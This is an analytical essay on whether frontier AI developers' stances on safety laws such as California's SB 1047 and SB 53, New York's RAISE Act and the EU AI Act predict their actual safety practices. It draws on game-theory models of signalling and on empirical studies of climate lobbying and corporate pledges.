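# Do AI companies' public policy positions predict their actual safety practices?

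## The question, the companies and the laws they took sides on

Since 2023, lawmakers in several American states, in Congress and in the European Union have worked on rules to keep the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models from causing mass harm. The companies that develop these models have publicly endorsed some of the rules and opposed others. A company's policy position is what it supports, opposes or asks to change in a specific law or proposal, in its own name or through a body that speaks for it. Its safety practice is what it does about the risks of its models, such as testing them, publishing the results, securing its systems and acting on warnings. Legislators, employees and the public often treat a company's policy position as evidence of its safety practice.

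OpenAI and xAI show why the link between policy positions and safety practices needs testing. In August 2024, California's legislature was close to a final vote on SB 1047, a bill that would have barred developers from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe. On 21 August OpenAI (2024), the maker of ChatGPT, sent the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, a letter opposing it. Five days later Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote that California "should probably pass" the bill (Fortune, 2024). In July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine developers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. They ranked OpenAI above xAI, the reverse of what the two positions on the bill would suggest. OpenAI scored 2.28 and xAI 0.65, on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

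A comparison of two companies is weak evidence. Musk posted under his own name, and almost two years separate the statements from the grades. The grades are also not fully independent of the positions, because engagement with safety regulation is one of the scorecard's 37 indicators. OpenAI's letter endorsed the bill's aim of safe development and objected mainly that the federal government, not a state, should regulate frontier models. Either a careful company or a careless one looking for a respectable reason to avoid regulation could take that position, so an outsider can't determine from the letter alone which kind of company wrote it.

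### Three claims that sound alike

"Positions predict practice" can mean that, at a given time, the companies that favor stricter safety laws also test more and disclose more. This correlation is the weakest version of the claim and the easiest to check, since it only requires ranking the same companies by position and by practice. It can hold even if neither influences the other. For example, executives who worry about catastrophes might both endorse laws and pay for testing.

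A position predicts practice in the strict sense only if it helps an observer forecast next year's practice better than today's practice alone would. Suppose a company publishes thorough test results in 2024, endorses a safety law in 2025 and publishes thorough results again in 2026. Its position and practice correlate, but the endorsement added no information, because anyone who had read the 2024 results would already have expected thorough results in 2026.

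The causal claim is that taking a position changes what the company does afterwards. Endorsing a law might make a company more careful, because its staff and the press will hold it to its word, or less careful, if the goodwill it earns lets the company neglect safety unnoticed. Such an effect can exist without a correlation across companies. If the least careful developers endorsed a law and then improved until they matched the others, comparing the companies at that point would show no relationship between endorsement and safety practices.

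Which claim matters depends on who is asking. A legislator deciding how far to trust a company's letter, or an engineer choosing an employer, wants prediction. An advocacy group that presses companies to endorse bills in the hope of making them safer is betting on causation. (It may still want the endorsement for another reason, since a law that passes binds every company it covers.)

### Who relies on the inference

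After OpenAI's letter on SB 1047, two of its former researchers wrote a reply criticizing both the company's opposition to the bill and its approach to safety, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). Wiener presented the bill as a way to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. On that description, a company that objects appears to be backing out of its promises. But the description leaves out how much the bill added to those promises, and the meaning of a company's opposition to a law depends heavily on how strict the law is.

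The Future of Life Institute treats a company's general promises to be careful and its positions on particular bills as separate evidence, and it criticizes the promises. Its 2026 report calls stated commitments an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice, but the same passage groups a company's "legislative stance" with its commercial conduct, as behavior that its reassuring public messages fail to match.

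If policy positions don't predict safety practices, judging companies by them can lead people to trust a bill's supporters too much and its opponents too little. Legislators may let a careless company influence a bill's wording, and go easier on it later, because it endorsed the bill. They may also dismiss a correct warning about a badly drafted clause because it came from an opponent. Employees who choose a company for its policy positions may end up with less influence over safety than they expected. And if endorsing a bill reliably makes people trust a company, the companies with the weakest safety practices have the most to gain from doing it.

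### The companies and the basic terms

The five companies compared most closely are all frontier developers, meaning that they train AI models among the most capable in existence.

- Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, makes the Claude models.
- OpenAI, founded in 2015 as a research laboratory, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models.
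- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became known in AI for its Llama models, which it let outsiders download.
- xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, makes the chatbot Grok.

Meta let people download its models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who copies the weights can run or alter the model without the developer's permission, so theft of the weights is a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

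A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm, such as by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by breaking into a computer network on its own. A safety framework is a document in which a company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. When the company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card (some companies call it a model card), which is a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. An outsider can partly check whether a company did what it said it would do by comparing the framework with the system card.

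### The laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or **SB 1047**, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to secure such a model before training it, be able to shut it down completely, write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that a threshold based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024).

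**SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026).** Newsom signed this law exactly a year after the veto. It is narrower than the vetoed bill but keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk whenever they release a new frontier model, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers must also report serious incidents, and the law protects employees who raise alarms about catastrophic risk.

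New York's **RAISE Act** takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She had reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto the bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a compromise that adopted much of the California law and kept several New York provisions. The text printed by the New York State Senate (2026) adds a shorter deadline for incident reports, a disclosure statement that large developers must file to operate in the state, and an office that can write further reporting rules.

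Illinois's **SB 315**, signed in July 2026, takes effect in January 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin in January 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first American state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Otherwise it closely follows the California and New York laws.

**The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice.** The Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. In July 2025 the European Commission published the voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how a company can show that it meets these duties.

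**Federal preemption** is when a national law cancels or blocks state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it that July by a vote of 99 to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a preemption law for frontier AI. Such a law would work immediately, because SB 1047 and SB 53 both include a clause that makes them give way to federal law.

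### How much each law asks

Support for a law means little if the law only requires what its supporters already do. The table therefore orders the laws by how much they require beyond what the leading developers do voluntarily. This order is a judgment, explained below the table.

| Order | Law | Incident reports due | Highest penalty | Main demand beyond earlier practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SB 1047 | 72 hours | 10% of the model's training compute cost, 30% for repeat violations, plus damages | A legal ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk |
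| 2 | EU AI Act | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A duty to reduce risk, under a regulator that can restrict a model |
| 3 | Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | A yearly independent audit |
| 4 | RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Registration and an office that can add reporting rules |
| 5 | SB 53 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | Legal force for a company's own framework |
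| 6 | Preemption with no federal standard | None | None | Nothing, and it removes state duties |

SB 1047 comes first because it would have judged companies against a standard that they did not write. California, New York and Illinois now let each company write its own framework and penalize it for violating that framework, so a company with a vague one has few specific commitments to violate. Companies can also change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under SB 1047, a developer could have fully followed its own protocol and still have broken the law by releasing a model that was too dangerous. The maximum penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety would have exceeded $10 million for even the cheapest model trained from scratch that the bill covered, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

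The rules on stolen weights also differ. SB 1047 would have required a report whenever a theft of model weights demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law count unauthorized access to the weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, the developer might not have to report it to any of the three states as a critical safety incident.

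The second and third places are the least certain. The EU Act has stronger substantive requirements than the Illinois law, since developers must reduce systemic risks and the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model. It also reaches smaller models, presuming systemic risk from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Illinois has stricter rules on verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents and can't hold a financial interest in the developer or accept payment that depends on the findings. The developer must also publish a redacted copy of the report. The EU Act ranks higher here because the Illinois audit checks whether a company followed its framework, not whether the framework was strict enough. Someone who trusts auditors more than regulators could reasonably reverse the two.

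SB 53 comes last among the laws that impose duties, partly because, according to its own findings, the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice. California's legislators also found that some developers still reported too little or too inconsistently. A system card with the right contents satisfies the law's reporting duty. Much of what SB 53 added was legal force. After January 2026, a large developer risked a penalty if it ignored its own framework or made a materially misleading statement about following it. Because the law now requires publication, a framework may show only that a company obeys California law, whereas before 2026 it showed that the company had chosen to write one.

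The order describes the leading developers as a group, and the same law can require very different changes from two companies. For a developer that already publishes detailed risk assessments with every model, SB 53 mostly adds paperwork and some legal exposure. A developer that publishes little has to develop tests, hire staff and write the documents first, so it accepts a larger burden when it endorses the same bill.

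## What each explanation of a company's stance predicts

The same law burdens some developers far more than others, so two companies may endorse it for different reasons. Economists and political scientists have long studied why firms support or oppose regulation, mostly in industries that pollute. Their work suggests four explanations for an AI company's stance. The stance may be cheap talk, a statement that has no direct consequences for the company and doesn't commit it to anything. An endorsement may be a costly signal, an act that is easier for a careful company than for a careless one. It may be strategic, intended to hurt rivals or prevent a stricter law. Or the company may be endorsing what it already does. More than one of these explanations can hold for the same company, but they predict different patterns in the evidence.

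### Cheap talk

A developer usually knows more than legislators do about how dangerous its models are. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed situations like this, in which a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender can send any message, true or false, without expense or penalty. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender will reveal only a range in which the truth lies, and that the receiver can expect to learn more when the two want similar things.

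Suppose the risk warrants a rule of strictness t, between 0 (no rule) and 1 (the strictest possible). The legislator wants a rule of strictness t but doesn't know t and considers every value equally likely. The company knows t but wants the rule to be laxer by b. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one it wants. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture notes on game theory, solves an equivalent case step by step.

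Full honesty can't last in this setting. If the legislator believed whatever figure the company reported, a company with b = 0.1 and a true risk of 0.8 would report 0.7 and get the rule it wanted. A legislator who expected this would add 0.1 to the reported figure, and the company would then understate the risk by more than 0.1.

A rougher message can survive. Suppose the company says only "low" or "high", depending on whether the risk is below or above some cut c. After "low" the legislator sets the rule in the middle of the lower range, at c/2, and after "high" in the middle of the upper range, at (c + 1)/2. The company will keep to this arrangement only if, when the risk is exactly at the cut, it finds the two rules equally good. The rule it wants, c − b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

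c − b = ½ × [c/2 + (c + 1)/2], which gives c = ½ + 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut falls at 0.7, and the legislator sets a rule of 0.35 after "low" and 0.85 after "high". A company that knows the risk is 0.65 wants a rule of 0.55, which is closer to 0.35 than to 0.85, so it says "low". If the risk is 0.8, the company wants 0.7, and it says "high" because 0.35 is further below that than 0.85 is above it. Three different messages would be credible only if b were below 1/12, or about 0.083. As b grows, the cut moves up, reaching 1 at b = 0.25. If b is 0.25 or more, the company says "low" whatever it knows, and the legislator learns nothing.

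With b = 0.1, "low" covers 70% of the possible risks and "high" only 30%, so a company's admission of serious danger is rarer and more precise than its reassurance. The two messages together cut the legislator's expected squared error from 0.083 to 0.031, even though the company can send either one without penalty. But Dean points out that another outcome is always possible, in which the legislator ignores everything the company says and the company has no reason to choose its words carefully.

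The example above concerns how dangerous the technology is. Cheap talk is less informative about how careful a company is, which is what someone who treats a stance as evidence of safety practice wants to know. Partial honesty was possible in the example because a company that knew of a greater risk also wanted a somewhat stricter rule. But careful and careless companies both want legislators to think they are careful. If a statement reliably earned that reputation, every company would make it, and it would no longer distinguish the careful companies from the careless ones.

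A general call for sensible regulation is cheap talk almost by definition, since it names no duty. A company that endorses a specific bill also risks almost nothing if the bill has no chance of passing, or if it will pass whatever the company does. Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, a study of American business and climate policy, note that a firm could even propose a policy it expects to fail, in order to stall the process. If AI companies' positions are cheap talk, they should be unrelated to the companies' testing, disclosure or security practices. Support for regulation should be strongest while a law is vague or distant, and objections should increase as a strict bill nears a vote.

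### A costly signal

An endorsement is better evidence of careful practices if a careless company would lose by making it. Suppose that endorsing a bill earns a company goodwill worth 10 from legislators, customers and job applicants, and that the bill passes only if the company endorses it. Complying with the law would cost a careful company 4, because it already runs most of the required tests, and a careless one 15. Endorsing would therefore gain the careful company 6 and lose the careless one 5. Only the careful company would endorse, so observers could infer from an endorsement that the company is careful.

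If the law is weak and costs the careful company 1 and the careless one 3, their net gains are 9 and 7, so both endorse it. The endorsement therefore doesn't help distinguish careful companies from careless ones, and an observer who gave even odds that a company was careful should give the same odds afterward.

Opposition to a very strict law may also fail to distinguish careful companies from careless ones. If compliance costs 12 for a careful company and 40 for a careless one, and endorsing the bill brings a benefit of 10, neither company endorses it. A company's stance is informative only when the benefit lies between the two costs. Under this explanation, a careful company could have opposed SB 1047, the strictest law in the ranking above, because compliance would have cost more than any goodwill from endorsing it was worth.

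The more the public rewards companies for endorsing a law, the stricter the law has to be before an endorsement is evidence of care. If people came to treat endorsements as proof of care and the goodwill rose from 10 to 20, the careless company would endorse the law that costs it 15.

A large expense doesn't by itself show that a company is careful. Dean explains that signalling keeps senders honest because different kinds of sender pay different costs. Kartik, in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, contrasts this with "burning money", where the cost is the same whatever the sender privately knows. If an advertising campaign for a bill costs every company 8 and brings each one 10, careful and careless companies will both pay for it. Such spending shows how much a company wants the bill to pass, but it separates careful companies from careless ones only if they gain different amounts from its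 passing.

The example also overstates how informative an endorsement is, because it assumes that one company's endorsement decides whether a bill passes. If the endorsement raised the chance of passage by only 20 percentage points, the careless company's expected loss would be 3 (20% of 15), far less than the 10 it gains in goodwill, so it would endorse the strict law as well. It would be deterred only if its endorsement raised the chance by more than 67 points. Lax enforcement weakens the signal in the same way, because a careless company can ignore much of a law that nobody enforces. An endorsement is therefore most informative early, when the outcome is open and few other developers have taken a side, and carries very little information once a governor has promised to sign the bill.

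An action can avoid this problem, because the company bears its cost whether or not a law passes. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) describes two firms and a government that doesn't know how expensive a cleaner technology would be. One firm can use it more cheaply than the other. If that firm would profit from a mandatory rule only when the technology is cheap, the government can believe its announcement that the technology is cheap. If it would profit either way, the announcement isn't credible, and the firm has to convince the government by adopting the technology before any law requires it.

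In Denicolò's numerical example, each firm earns 0.111 without a rule. A rule would raise the better-placed firm's profit to 0.174 if the technology is cheap and to 0.141 if it is expensive. The firm gains either way, so the government can't infer the technology's cost from the firm's support for the rule. Adopting the technology early costs the firm nothing if it is cheap and 0.049 if it is expensive. A firm with high costs would therefore profit from adopting early to win the rule only if the period after the law counts for more than 1.65 times as much as the period before it. When the later period counts for enough, such a firm will sometimes adopt early, and the government can no longer be sure that early adoption means the technology is cheap. Similarly, an AI company that opens its models to outside testers before any law requires it gives better evidence than one that only endorses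 such a law. But a careless company that expects a large enough reward might do the same.

If endorsements are costly signals, companies that endorse a law should have better safety practices, mainly when the law is strict enough to hurt a careless company. The company would already be careful when it endorsed the law, but outsiders may not see this until later. Of the four explanations, this one makes a company's position most useful for forecasting, because the position is evidence of care that the company's published documents don't yet show.

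### Strategic endorsement

In Denicolò's example, the better-placed firm profits from a rule that raises its own costs because the rule raises its rival's costs more, cutting the rival's profit from 0.111 to 0.028 or less. Salop and Scheffman (1983) gave the general condition in *Raising Rivals' Costs*: a dominant firm gains if its rivals' higher costs push up the price it can charge by more than its own average cost rises. The firm doesn't have to sell at a loss, as in a price war, or drive anyone out of business. They mention that a mandatory product standard could exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

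A firm that supports regulation to protect its market share is unlikely to say so in public. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) describes how an alliance can let other groups make the public case. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays, and so did bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally and wanted less competition. Both groups benefited, while the public thought the laws served only the common good. In AI policy, groups worried about catastrophes could have the Baptists' role and a leading developer the bootleggers'. The advocates' sincerity isn't evidence of the developer's motives, but the law could still be a good one even if the developer supports it out of self-interest.

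Regulatory capture is the broader theory that rules end up serving the industry they are supposed to restrain. *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection* (Grey, 2017) summarizes the economist George Stigler, whose 1971 paper is a standard source for the theory, as arguing that regulation across the economy is largely the result of firms seeking profit. In AI, the usual version is that leading developers want safety laws to keep startups out of the market. That version fits SB 53 poorly, because the law exempts small developers from its framework duties. Anyone who suspects capture in SB 53 has to show that the law burdens some large developers more than others, or that its supporters expect legislators to extend it to smaller companies.

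None of this explains why a rule costs one firm less than its rivals. *Corporate Lobbying for Environmental Protection* (Grey, 2018) models how that difference can arise. Two identical polluting firms each decide whether to pay for a clean technology. The government then sets an emissions tax, weighing public welfare against the firms' political contributions, and the firms sell their goods. For a range of investment costs, one firm adopts the clean technology and lobbies for a high tax, while the other keeps its old plant and lobbies against it. The clean firm gets more of what it wants because it gains more from a higher tax than its rival loses.

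The equations in the 2017 version can be worked through for an example market of fixed size in which each unit of dirty output does damage of 0.3.

- If neither firm invests, each has half the market and earns 0.0625.
- If one invests and the government ignores lobbying, the tax equals the damage, 0.3. The clean firm takes 80% of the market and earns 0.160 before paying for the technology, a gain of 0.0975.
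- If one invests and the government gives political contributions a quarter of the weight of public welfare, the tax rises to 0.4. The clean firm takes 90% of the market and earns 0.174 after its contributions, a gain of 0.111.

Suppose the clean technology costs 0.10. A firm will buy it if it can lobby, because it then expects to influence the law, but not otherwise.

So a selfish endorsement can still be good evidence of a firm's practices. In Grey's model, the firm that demands strict rules is always the one that has already cleaned up, so a cynic who is right about its motive would still be wrong to doubt its technology. A developer that spends heavily on monitoring its models and then lobbies to make monitoring compulsory would be doing much the same. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI did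 something like this in August 2026, when it asked California to require monitoring during model development after adding costly safeguards of its own.

The inference applies only to practices the law covers, and only if the company's advantage comes from those practices. Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* uses a similar model of climate policy and finds that firms lobby for costly rules only when they have a significant cost advantage over competitors. That advantage can come from earlier investment in efficiency, but also from newer machinery or a location near cleaner power. AI companies can also have advantages unrelated to how careful they are. A very large company can spread the salaries of a compliance team over more revenue. A developer that sells access to its models keeps the weights private for commercial reasons, so a ban on publishing weights would cost it nothing, while Meta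 would have had to stop distributing Llama the way it did. Support for such a ban would therefore be evidence of a company's business model, but little evidence of how it tests its models.

Grey also concedes that the model often predicts badly, because polluting industries usually oppose regulation together. Trade associations may press their members to take the same position. A firm may not trust the next government to keep the law, or the firms that would gain may be too small to lobby effectively. A developer with good safety practices might therefore stay silent on a bill that would help it, or belong to a group that opposes the bill.

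A company can also support a weak law in order to prevent a strong one. Vormedal and Meckling call support "strategic" when a firm would rather have no law but accepts a moderate one for fear of something worse. (Their "sincere" support means that the law suits the firm's economic interests, so Grey's clean firm counts as sincere even though it is after its rival's customers.)

With the costs from the signalling example, a careless company gains more from this tactic than a careful one. Suppose the strict law has a 40% chance of passing and would cost the careful company 4 and the careless one 15. Passing the weak law first, at a cost of 1 to the careful company and 3 to the careless one, would cut that chance to 10%. If the strict law still passed, it would replace the weak one. The careful company's expected cost falls from 1.6 to 1.3, and the careless company's falls from 6 to 4.2, a saving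 six times as large. Both have a reason to back the weak law, but the careless one might support it more loudly because it saves more.

A federal law with few duties that cancels stricter state laws would serve this purpose especially well, because it would remove existing obligations as well as prevent future ones. But a company may want a single national rule for other reasons, such as avoiding the expense of following several. A better test is whether the company supports a federal bill as strict as the state laws it would replace. Vormedal and Meckling expect support meant to head off a stricter law to turn back into opposition quickly once the political pressure eases, so a company that loses interest in a weak law after the strict one fails probably backed it for that reason.

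### Endorsing what the company already does

In the last explanation, a company's position follows from its existing practice, with no plan to impress anyone or hurt a rival. The company already tests its models and publishes the results for its own reasons, perhaps because its staff insist on it or its customers ask for it. When a legislator later proposes to require both, the company loses little by agreeing and would have some trouble justifying an objection. This could well explain support for SB 53, since much of what the law did was make existing practices legally binding.

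One law can also affect a company's support for another. Vormedal and Meckling argue that a law changes the interests of the firms that must follow it. Some find that it costs less than they feared, and some want competitors in other places to face the same rules. An AI company that complies with California's law has little to lose from the parts of the Illinois law that copy it, so its support for those parts mostly shows that it complies with California's law. Its view of the Illinois audit requirement, which California's law lacks, is more informative.

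This explanation predicts that positions and practices correlate strongly at any one time, but knowing a company's position barely improves the forecast of someone who has read its system cards. The position can still be a useful shortcut for a legislator who has no time to read them.

Strategic endorsement and endorsement of existing practice are easy to confuse because in both cases a company supports a law requiring what it already does. Their predictions differ on individual clauses. A company that wants to hurt its rivals cares most about clauses that it meets and they don't, and has little to gain from clauses that everyone meets. A company that only endorses its own practice should accept any clause it meets, whatever its rivals do, and ask for changes to the clauses it doesn't meet. For instance, it might support a requirement to publish test results, which it already does, but object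 to an outside audit because it has never hired an auditor. If the rivals later catch up, only the strategic company loses its reason to support the law.

A company may also improve its testing because it expects a law, and later endorse the bill for the same reason, so a practice that came before the endorsement may still be a response to the bill. Denicolò cites researchers who faced this problem with two American environmental laws and couldn't tell whether firms had exceeded the old standards to influence the new ones or just to prepare for them. For AI companies, the useful comparison is between the date of a practice and the date when the law first looked likely.

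### The predictions side by side

A positive correlation between positions and practices would fit three of the five rows below, so by itself it would do little to show which explanation is right. Timing and the treatment of strict laws distinguish the explanations better. Strategic endorsement has two rows because its two possible motives, hurting rivals and heading off a stricter law, lead to nearly opposite predictions.

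| Explanation | Expected correlation between support for safety laws and safety practice | Which comes first | Treatment of weak laws | Treatment of strict laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | About zero | Neither | Supports them | Praises the aim, then objects as a vote approaches |
| Costly signal | Positive on strict laws, about zero on weak ones | Care, then the position, then practice that outsiders can see | Careful and careless companies both support them | Only careful companies support them, and none do if the cost is too high |
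| Strategic endorsement to hurt rivals | Positive if the company's advantage comes from its safety practice, about zero if it comes from size or business model | Practice or another advantage, then the position | Shows little interest, because they barely burden rivals | Supports them if rivals would pay much more |
| Strategic endorsement to head off a stricter law | Zero or negative | The threat of a strict law, then the position | Supports them while the threat lasts | Opposes them |
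| Endorsing what the company already does | Strongly positive | Practice, then the position | Supports them if it already complies | Supports the clauses it already meets and asks to change the rest |

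## What studies of other industries found

Five frontier developers are too few to test these predictions statistically, because one unusual company can reverse the result. Researchers who study pollution and corporate conduct can compare hundreds or thousands of firms, and US law requires many of those firms to report their lobbying and toxic emissions. The findings may not apply to AI, but they give a rough idea of how well a company's public stance usually predicts its conduct.

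### Climate lobbying

In *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying*, Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch (2016) compared what 1,141 American firms spent on climate lobbying from 2006 to 2009 with their greenhouse gas emissions. They searched the lobbying reports that firms must file for words such as "greenhouse" and for two major climate bills, and counted all the spending in any report that mentioned one. The emissions figures came from Trucost, a data company that estimates emissions for firms that don't disclose them. Because lobbying might also affect emissions, they compared each year's spending with the previous year's emissions.

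Firms lobbied on climate in only 460 of the 3,194 firm-years in the data (a firm-year is one firm in one year). Firms with higher emissions were more likely to lobby. Among firms that did lobby, however, the dirtiest and the cleanest spent more than those in between, after adjusting for size, sector and other factors. Delmas and colleagues give an explanation close to the theory of strategic endorsement, but add that firms in the middle have little at stake.

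Total spending therefore doesn't show which side a company is on. American lobbying reports give the amount and the subject, but they don't have to state whether the client wants a bill to pass. These were the five biggest spenders on climate lobbying in 2008:

| Company | Climate lobbying ($ million) | Greenhouse gas emissions (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil | 29.00 | 306 |
| PG&E | 27.25 | 4.26 |
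| General Electric | 18.66 | 28.6 |
| Southern Company | 13.98 | 165 |
| General Motors | 13.10 | 66.1 |

PG&E, a California utility, spent almost as much as ExxonMobil but had about one-seventieth of its emissions. It supported a cap-and-trade system for carbon, and in 2009 it left the U.S. Chamber of Commerce because the Chamber opposed carbon regulation.

The study's main weakness is that it infers which side firms took from how much they emitted. PG&E is also a poor example of the clean end of the curve, because it emitted more than five times the 0.80 million tons that Delmas and colleagues give as the bottom of the U. (Their published coefficients seem to put the bottom nearer 4 million tons, which would place PG&E almost at the point where the model predicts the least spending.) The study also leaves out trade associations, although the Chamber alone spent more than $60 million lobbying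 against climate legislation in 2008.

In the working paper *Environmental lobbying, innovation, and the green transition* (2022, last revised June 2026), Kwon, Lowry and Verardo tried to infer the missing direction of firms' environmental lobbying from the personal political donations of the lobbyists each firm hired. They classified an environmental filing as "green" if its lobbyists gave mostly to Democrats and "brown" if they gave mostly to Republicans. They then compared the direction of lobbying with the toxic emissions that firms must report to the Environmental Protection Agency, using about 2,000 firm-years.

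Firms that lobbied more against environmental rules ("brown" lobbying) polluted more afterwards. When the brown share of a firm's lobbying budget was about 17 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), its toxic emissions were 23% higher the next year and 18% higher in the third year. Lobbying for environmental rules ("green" lobbying) did not clearly predict emissions, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an equally large effect. The results therefore don't establish that a firm's support for environmental rules is less informative than its opposition.

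Kwon and colleagues also didn't adjust for a firm's current emissions, so its lobbying may not improve a prediction based on those emissions. Party donations are only an indirect measure of the direction of a firm's lobbying. They do seem to capture more than its general politics, since Republican-leaning lobbying on other subjects didn't predict emissions.

Firms mostly lobbied for policies that matched their existing practices. Those whose annual reports described greener operations did more green lobbying, whichever party was in power. Green patents predicted green lobbying much less reliably. Among firms that lobbied, those with green patents did brown lobbying in 21.2% of firm-years and green lobbying in 18.7%, and the patents didn't predict lower emissions. An AI company could similarly publish safety research while lobbying against a rule that would require it to apply the results.

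### The chemical industry's pledge

Joining an industry pledge resembles endorsing a law more than lobbying does, because companies join pledges and endorse laws in public. In 1989 the American chemical industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a program of safety and environmental codes. The industry's reputation had collapsed during the 1980s, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. But the codes set no targets for emissions, and a company could have met the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association didn't require outside checks.

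*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. King and Lenox weighted each facility's reported releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared the total with the total expected for a facility of its size and type.

Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the program began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In the simplest comparison they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between firms. The adjusted test had little statistical power because it relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

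Companies that polluted heavily had good reasons to join. Membership gave them some protection after an accident, because they could show that they had followed accepted practice. It also made careless companies harder to distinguish from careful ones. Larger and better-known companies also joined more often, probably because they had more reputation to lose.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued to improve at about their old rate. An observer who looked only at members would have seen a large improvement and might have credited the pledge. Similarly, an AI company that tests more after endorsing a law may just be following the rest of the industry.

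### The Business Roundtable and the UN Global Compact

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a group of leaders of large American companies. The statement committed them to serving employees, communities and other groups as well as shareholders. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether the signatories behaved better than their peers.

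Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared 141 publicly traded signatories with 3,961 other companies, which they weighted to resemble the signatories in size, profitability and other respects. They measured conduct by penalties for breaking federal laws, most often workplace safety rules. In the years they compared, 2018 and 2020, signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have at least one violation. The gap didn't narrow after the signing.

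*CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) found that signing was associated with better corporate conduct, measured mainly by Refinitiv's environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores. Signatories scored higher than other companies in 2019, including on their treatment of employees and on emissions, and their already high scores on employees and communities improved further in later years. They were also slightly more likely to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

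Much of the disagreement comes from how each team measured conduct. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that ESG ratings placed signatories above their peers, even though the signatories broke the law more often. They had earlier found that such ratings reflect how much a company discloses, not how well it complies with the law. *Here's How the Business Roundtable Stacks Up on Serving its Stakeholders*, by the research group JUST Capital, likewise rated 134 signatories well above average in most areas. Companies that sign public statements may publish more about themselves. If so, an AI safety scorecard that gives credit for published documents could show a link between endorsements and good practice when endorsements are linked only to publishing more.

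The violation records are also incomplete, because they contain only the violations that regulators found and penalized. The pandemic made 2020 an unusual year, though a comparison of 2017–18 with 2020–21 gave similar results. Whether a company left Russia can be measured without relying on what the company discloses, but leaving has little to do with most of what the statement promised.

By November 2022, another 59 companies had signed. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that the original signatories had worse records than their peers, while the late signers were no different from companies that never signed. The signalling theory would predict that the original signatories were the more sincere group, because they took a greater risk by signing before they could know how the public would react. The late group is small, but the result is a reason not to trust an endorsement just because it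 came early.

Another way to test a pledge is to see whether the company changed its rules. According to Fortune (2021), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita looked for such changes in the bylaws, governance guidelines and other documents of 136 signatories. They concluded that the statement was mostly for show, partly because almost none of the chief executives had asked their boards to approve it. The Business Roundtable strongly objected to their method.

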